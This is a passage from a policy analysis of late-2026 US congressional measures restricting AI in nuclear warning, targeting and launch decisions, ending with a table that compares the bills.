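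The word "detonation" raises a smaller problem, because nuclear warheads already have automatic fuzes. Lawyers would have to treat a fuze as carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and Lowther and McGiffin could make the same argument for their automatic mode. A good reply is that a fuze doesn't judge whether the country is under attack, but it would be safer to write that distinction into the statute.

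The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Its reasons are not clear, but such a ban would restrict the Pentagon far more than a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons. Targeting includes finding mobile launchers, matching weapons to targets and estimating damage, and planners already use software for much of it. A ban would also be in tension with Section 1638, in which Congress praised AI for making planning more efficient. But a model's error in targeting could shape a strike long before the President sees the options, and rivals have the most reason to fear American AI in this role. A requirement to test and disclose such tools might have been a workable compromise.

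Other parts of the draft could matter more than the ban, provided they apply to nuclear systems. The committee would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the department had kept such a record of AI errors in warning and planning, Congress would have better evidence than commanders' assurances. The draft also makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

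### An unfinished bill

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most House Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, not AI, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason.

Staff began merging the two versions in September without a Senate vote. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust limits on military AI in the merged bill. By mid-November the leaders of the two armed services committees had not yet met to discuss the remaining disputes, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm still expected the bill to become law, though not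 before December. Its list of major disputes includes total spending, Iran, weapons repair and foreign shipyards, but not AI. The omission may mean that nobody objects to the ban on launch by AI, but it may also mean that negotiators could drop the ban without much notice, especially if the House version has no equivalent.

The outlook had worsened by early December. Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that twelve senators were asking to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine had predicted that Congress would resolve the NDAA and defence spending at the same time, which would tie the bill to an even harder argument. A headline listed beside Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* described support for the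 NDAA as "tenuous". There was no public sign of a final text.

If Congress doesn't finish, the committee's draft and all five 2026 bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so the sponsors could try again from a stronger position. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In the table, a measure "binds" if officials would break the law by ignoring it.

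| Measure | Warning and attack assessment | Planning and targeting | Launch | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Not covered | Bars target selection, but only by an autonomous weapon | Bars launch without meaningful human control | Would have; it lapsed |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Endorses AI for the security of warning networks | Endorses AI for efficient planning | States that AI should not compromise human action in carrying out the President's decisions | No; it is in force |
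| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | General AI security rules; assessment only of systems with 500 or more users | Same | No specific rule found | Yes, for the general rules |
| Slotkin bill, 2026 | No nuclear rule reported | No nuclear rule reported | Bars AI from authorising a launch | Would, if passed |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | No nuclear rule reported | Bars AI in nuclear targeting | Restricts AI in nuclear weapons deployment | Would, if passed |
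| Schiff bill, 2026 | Perhaps, if assessment counts as a decision "involving" nuclear use | Perhaps, for the same reason | Bars removing humans from decisions on nuclear use | Would, if passed |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill, 2026 | No nuclear rule reported | No nuclear rule reported | General rules on autonomous weapons | Would, if passed |
| Coons–Reed bill, 2026 | Review of AI capabilities, with an exemption that may exclude warning models | Same | Bars AI for the decision to launch | Would, if passed |
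| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA | General AI rules; reach over warning models unclear | Leaves out Gillibrand's targeting ban | Bars AI for the decision to launch or detonate | Would, if passed; unresolved in early December 2026 |
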